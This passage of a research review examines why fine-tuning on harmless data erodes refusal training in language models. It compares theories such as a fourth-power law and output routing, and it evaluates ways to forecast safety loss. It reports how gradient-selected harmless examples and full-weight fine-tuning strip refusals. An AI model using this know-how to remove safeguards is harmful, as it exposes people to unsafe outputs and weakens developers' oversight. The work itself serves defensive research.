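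For comparison, another model was trained on the verdicts only in the instruction stage. The first model, which had learned to give verdicts in pretraining, caught 91.2% of unsafe responses and the comparison model 80.4%, although the first also raised slightly more false alarms. Both stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data soon stopped the comparison model from giving verdicts, while the first model retained the behaviour much better. Gradient size by position can't explain this difference, since both models were trained to give verdicts at regular intervals through their responses. Pretraining gave the first model far more examples of verdicts, in far more varied text.

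That durability depended on two controls that only a company hosting the model could apply. The company mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data, and it started every reply with the marker that opens a verdict. When Li and colleagues removed both controls, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on harmless data, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful data. The model had been trained to give such verdicts about every hundred words since the start of pretraining, but fine-tuning could still easily remove the behaviour.

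## Can internal measurements predict when later fine-tuning will break safety training?

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can be enough to undo a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for just 25 updates on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Some of the models had first received extra refusal training on 256 or 10,000 examples, after which they answered none of the requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered and its score on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%.

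| Model | Extra refusal examples | Harmful requests answered, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen | 0 | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

It is unclear why refusals collapse when other abilities mostly survive. This pattern is easier to see in Qwen, which lost only 6 to 10% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU, than in Llama, which lost 31 to 42%.

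Developers would like to know in advance when fine-tuning will break a model's safety training. Many internal measurements differ between models that kept their refusals and models that lost them, but finding a difference after training doesn't show that the measurement could have predicted the loss. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) requires the forecaster to state, before any training, the probability that a given dataset will make a given model choose misaligned answers more often. A shift counts only if it exceeds a threshold that at most 5% of held-out harmless training runs cross. When the study is about harmless training itself, the shift should instead exceed the variation between repeated runs. An internal measurement should also work on models or datasets that weren't used to choose it, and predict better than simpler methods.

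### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sharply a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a small weight change Δ,

KL divergence between old and new outputs ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over responses y sampled from the model, where s is the gradient of log π(y | x) with respect to the weights. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalue is the sharpness in that direction. If two directions have eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, a step of length 0.1 along the first changes the outputs by 0.5, and a step of the same length along the second changes them by 0.00005.

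Real fine-tuning damages refusals far more than we would expect if they depended on only a few sharp directions and unrelated training changed the weights at random. In a model with n weights, a random step puts, on average, d/n of its squared length into any d chosen directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million, which should rarely disturb refusals.

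### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, attribute the damage to the way the fine-tuning gradient turns as the weights move. Their theory, from February 2026, has three conditions:

1. A few directions contain nearly all of the Fisher information for safety, and each of them is sharp.
2. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient g is almost at right angles to these directions.
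3. As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards them.

They treat training as continuous movement down the gradient. After a short time t, the weights have changed by approximately

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

where H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and Hg describes how the gradient changes along the path. By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, so movement there grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, which gives

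safety loss ≥ ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8, apart from smaller terms

Here γ is the size of Hg in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sharpness. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴ = 16.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows the process. Suppose refusals depend only on u, with a safety loss of ½ × 100 × u², where 100 is the sharpness, and the fine-tuning loss is −v − uv. At u = v = 0, the fine-tuning loss slopes only along v, so a developer who checked only the first gradient would see no threat to refusals. But training raises v, and once v is above 0, the fine-tuning loss also slopes along u. Early in training, u is about t²/2 at time t. At t = 0.1, u is about 0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.00125. At t = 0.2, u is about 0.02 and the safety loss is about 0.02, 16 times as large.

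### Gaps in the derivation

Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model's outputs exactly match the ideal safe responses, so the safety loss has no slope at the start. Without this assumption, the safety loss would have a further term proportional to t, which is larger than t⁴ early in training and could make the model either less safe or safer. Real models don't meet this assumption, and the Llama chat model above already answered 6.2% of harmful requests.

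An appendix replaces optimality with a weaker assumption, that every small weight change Δ reduces safety by at least ½ΔᵀFΔ minus a term proportional to the cube of the length of Δ. This assumption still requires a starting point with no slope, where no small adjustment could make the model safer, because the inequality would fail for any such adjustment.

The cubic term causes a second problem. The weights move at full speed in the insensitive directions, so the total distance grows in proportion to t, and the proof establishes a lower bound of γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³ for some constant C. When t is small enough, the t³ term outweighs the t⁴ term, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

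The two-weight model shows that the gap matters. Suppose that refusals depend on u − v²/2 rather than u alone. The sharp direction at the start is the same, and all three conditions still hold. But training moves v to about t and u to about t²/2, so u − v²/2 stays close to 0 and the refusals barely change. The training path stays close to the safe region because both curve in the same way. The three conditions therefore make damage possible but not inevitable, contrary to what Springer and colleagues claim.

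### What the experiments tested

The paper's experiments did not track safety loss over training time, so they do not test the predicted fourth-power growth. They also did not measure γ, because the second derivatives require too much computation.

The first question was whether the Fisher information is concentrated in a few directions. The researchers estimated it from the gradients of 100 safe responses, each compressed to 4,096 numbers, and found that the eigenvalues fell steeply. Some concentration was guaranteed, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

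The second was an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the weight change from fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When training changed all the weights, the overlap score was generally higher for datasets of harmful answers, risky financial advice or bad medical advice than for ordinary datasets. With LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weights, there was no clear relationship.

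Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. Computing it doesn't require testing the model's behaviour, but it does require ΔW, which exists only after training. The score also failed in the case closest to the puzzle. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless Alpaca examples, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70, but the examples' overlap score did not clearly stand out from those of the ordinary datasets.

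### The output-routing account

Guo and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal, a step they call output routing.

Their main evidence is the sharpness of each block of weights, meaning the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher information. Extra refusal training had lowered the sharpness for safety about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix. For comparison, they trained a model on science questions and then on the same harmless examples. Its sharpness for correct science answers rose by a factor of only 1.2 in that matrix, and Llama's accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

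The researchers measured the rise in Fisher information after the refusals had collapsed and did not use it to forecast the outcome for any other model. The rise may even be a result of the collapse, because they used the "empirical" Fisher information, which takes gradients for a prescribed refusal instead of for the model's own responses. For a model with one weight w that refuses with probability p = σ(w), the true Fisher information is p(1 − p) and the empirical version is (1 − p)², which increases as refusal becomes less likely.

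| Stage | Probability of refusing | True Fisher information | Empirical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After safety training | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The empirical version falls when the model learns to refuse and rises when it stops refusing, whatever the mechanism. The 11.2-fold rise may therefore partly reflect that refusals had become less likely. That would not explain why the rise was limited to the final layers, so its location may still be informative.

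Guo and colleagues then looked for the refusal signal inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to the state after each layer. In the late layers of the model before the harmless fine-tuning, tokens that begin a refusal overtook tokens that begin an answer. After it, the refusal signal survived, with refusal tokens still rising in score through the middle and late layers, but the answering tokens rose earlier and ended with higher scores.

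To test causation, they copied the aligned model's state after the final layer, at the first position of the reply, into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and answering scores. They conclude that the final layer is the dominant cause. But only normalisation and unembedding come after that state, so copying it would transfer nearly the whole difference, whichever layers produced it. Copying earlier states had a smaller effect, which is better evidence because it suggests the fine-tuned late layers undid part of the repair.

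The recovery results are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Learning to refuse from scratch would probably take more. But the recovered models were benchmarked on question-answering tests, which can't show whether the models also refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Without changing any weights, starting each reply with a refusal phrase cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This is weaker evidence that the safety training survived, because even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun.

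If sharpness causes the collapse, a training method that seeks flat regions should prevent it. One such method, ASAM, reduced harmful compliance from 72.4% to 18.7% in the Qwen model with 256 refusal examples, but only from 85.7% to 77.6% in the matching Llama model.

### Is the aligned model sharp or flat?

The law of Springer and colleagues requires sharp directions in the aligned model, whereas Guo and colleagues measured an aligned model that was flat almost everywhere. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because curvature can be concentrated in a few directions whether it is large or small. For example, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 are as concentrated as eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, since the first makes up 98% of the total in both cases. Both groups found concentrated curvature, and in Guo and colleagues' baseline model the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the measured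 total for safety and 27% for science questions.

The fourth-power law also depends on the size of the eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue fell a hundredfold, so would the bound, and the flatter model should keep its refusals for longer. But after later fine-tuning, Llama's harmful compliance rose by 59.6 percentage points when it had first been trained on 10,000 refusals and by 69.2 points when it had not, a small benefit for so much flattening. Initial flatness, as Guo and colleagues measured it, was a poor predictor of how much harmful compliance would rise.

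The measurement probably exaggerates the flattening. In the one-weight model, safety training lowers the true Fisher information about 25-fold but the empirical version about 2,500-fold. Guo and colleagues also took their 100 safety prompts from the refusal training data, where the aligned model's gradients would be especially small. Measuring sharpness on new harmful requests, with responses sampled from the model itself, would show how flat aligned models are.

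### Are there separate directions for safety?

If safety had its own directions in weight space, developers could monitor or protect them. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version's weights and took the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers and compared the resulting weight changes with those directions.

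The alignment directions held no greater share of the change from harmful fine-tuning than of the change from maths fine-tuning. For both maths skill and harmfulness, keeping only the part of a change that lay along these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping the same number of random directions. The researchers also trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the alignment directions from the result. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced maths accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. Training along these directions therefore appears to be effective whatever is being trained. The directions failed as a predictor in a fair test, since the researchers had fixed them before the later fine-tuning and tried them on new data.

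*Safety at One Shot* (2026) seems to disagree, but the subspace it finds could also contain part of other tasks' gradients. It reports that safety gradients lie in a low-dimensional subspace and that one refusal example gives nearly the same update direction as a whole batch, which would explain why a single example can restore refusals. To see how such a subspace could be shared, suppose every safety gradient points along (1, 0) and every maths gradient along (1, 1). The safety gradients span only one dimension, but half of each maths gradient's squared length lies along it.

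This kind of sharing would also undermine the second condition of Springer and colleagues' theory. Ponkshe and colleagues found that every pair of weight changes they compared overlapped more than random directions would. If a harmless gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, movement along them grows with training time t and safety loss grows with t², so doubling the training time only quadruples the loss. Springer and colleagues treat this as a separate and simpler case.

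Ponkshe and colleagues make the same argument about activations, based on their finding that harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping subspaces. A model could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt despite this overlap. For example, if harmful prompts produce activations at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), both lie on the same line, but a linear readout separates them perfectly. The accurate readouts of harm in *Any-Depth Alignment* are therefore compatible with complete overlap between the subspaces.

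Some defences rely on separate directions anyway. SafeLoRA, for example, projects fine-tuning updates onto the difference between aligned and base weights. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLoRA usually made two Llama models safer but less accurate at the task they were learning. When they trained Qwen3-8B on science questions and chose the most accurate SafeLoRA version, it gave harmful answers more often than the ordinary LoRA version (9.7% against 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate.

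### Stock refusals as outliers

The wording of refusals may also make them fragile. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In training, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, reaching near-perfect scores within roughly 100 steps. The gradients at the output layer were also similar in size, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary string, compared with 7.3 for responses written to fit each request. The researchers conclude that stock refusals are outliers that are easy to learn and easy to overwrite.

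Researchers have proposed perplexity as a warning sign. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means that tokens have a typical probability of 0.5. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each safety-trained model's responses to harmful requests under the original model, then trained the safety-trained model on 10,000 harmless instructions. Higher perplexity was associated with a larger rise in harmfulness, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset. When all the combinations were pooled, the correlation fell to 0.28, so perplexity accounted for only 8% of the variance in that rise.

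Perplexity can be measured before the later fine-tuning, unlike the 11.2-fold rise in sharpness. But the researchers calculated the correlations from the same runs that led them to the measure, and the low pooled correlation suggests that perplexity may predict poorly on a new model. They recommend perplexity for screening training data and do not claim that it causes forgetting.

Their outcome measure, the amount of safety a model loses, is also flawed because a model that is unsafe to begin with has little safety left to lose. Two of their Llama models had almost the same perplexity, 3.58 and 3.59. Fine-tuning raised one from 2.35 to 3.34 on the five-point harmfulness scale and the other from 3.98 to 4.13. The second model lost less safety but was still much more harmful at the end.

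Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar view of stock refusals from a theory of how training changes the probability of a safe response. They divide the change into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force that comes from the model's current distribution. In a simplified case where safe and unsafe responses begin with different tokens, the rebound is

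−π⁺ Σ aᵢ² + π⁻ Σ bⱼ²

π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe response, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the probabilities of each opening token within the two groups. Suppose that a model responds safely 90% of the time and its unsafe responses have ten equally likely openings. If its safe responses always open the same way, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they also have ten equally likely openings, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The model with one stock opening is pulled back eleven times as hard.

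The theory predicts that narrower safety data will produce less durable safety. The researchers tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four datasets, ranging from a fixed template to responses in many styles. Models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when compared at equal levels of safety, including when the later training used harmless Alpaca data. The theory correctly predicted the order of the datasets. But the researchers ranked the datasets by how they had built them and could not measure the forces inside the models, so they describe their results only as consistent with the theory.

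Another of their experiments shows why behaviour alone may not be enough to predict the effect of later fine-tuning. They gave models safety training for different lengths of time, reversed it until each model's safety score was back near its original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models with more safety training in the first stage relearned faster, so the models must have differed internally even though their scores were similar.

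### Predicting from the training data

The measurements closest to forecasts are those of the fine-tuning examples. One approach ranks harmless examples by how closely their gradients, calculated before any training, resemble those of harmful ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen this way raised harmful compliance to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

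Guo and colleagues did the opposite and trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Harmful compliance still reached 53 to 55% under one ranking method and 62 to 71% under another, compared with 63 to 83% for random examples. Conflicting gradients therefore make the collapse worse but aren't necessary for it. The random examples did far more damage here than in the earlier work, which left less room for the ranking to make a difference.

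Springer and colleagues' results contain a test of gradient ranking on new models, although they ran it for another purpose. Their selected Alpaca examples came from a ranking based on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Using them on newer models gave these harmfulness ratings:

| Model and training method | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | 3.70 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | 3.68 | 2.92 |
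| Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | 3.15 | 2.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 1.18 | 1.31 |

The ranking predicted which dataset would be more harmful in three of four cases. The test was small, with one selected set and one random set, but the measurement preceded fine-tuning and the models were new.

*DataShield* (2026) uses activations instead of gradients. It ranks examples by how far they shift a model along a direction that separates compliant responses from refusals. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples produced more harmful compliance than training on those chosen by rival methods, and training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked left models safer than they were before. Because the ranking was used to choose the training data, this is stronger evidence than a correlation found afterwards.

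Predicting the size of the effect is harder. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe responses after training on two harmless datasets. The rate before training was 40.75%. The forecasts were 52.10% and 47.25%, and the actual rates were 44.85% and 41.85%. The method ranked the datasets correctly, but a forecast of no change would have been closer for both.

Simple predictors can do well. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safety lasts longer when the fine-tuning data are less similar to the original safety data, which a developer with access to both can check in advance. The training method may be an even better predictor. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with 100 Alpaca examples, harmful compliance was between 59.6% and 85.7% in all six models when training changed every weight, and between 0.1% and 24.5% with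 LoRA, so the method alone was enough to predict which results would be in the higher range. Neither the overlap score nor the measurements of sharpness have done as well on models that were not used to develop them.

### Safety scores depend on capability

Safety scores after fine-tuning can be misleading, so a measurement that predicts them may not predict a real loss of safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often replied with a single letter, and an automated judge, Llama Guard, classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B trained this way, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, partly because the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

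The conclusion could also depend on the choice of test. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, the smallest model's harmful replies became rarer according to one judge, while its compliance became more common according to another. Harmfulness tended to rise during the first two passes and then fall, so the direction of the change depended on when the researchers stopped training. The fourth-power law covers only the earliest part of training and does not describe this later fall in harmfulness.

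Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by performance on the intended task and checking that replies are coherent before scoring their safety. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama models answered 68 to 75% of harmful requests, but their MMLU scores had fallen to between 28 and 31%, barely above guessing, so they had lost much more than their refusals. By that standard, the Qwen model with 256 refusal examples is much better evidence that safety training can fail on its own, because it answered 72.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples and still scored 70.9% on MMLU.
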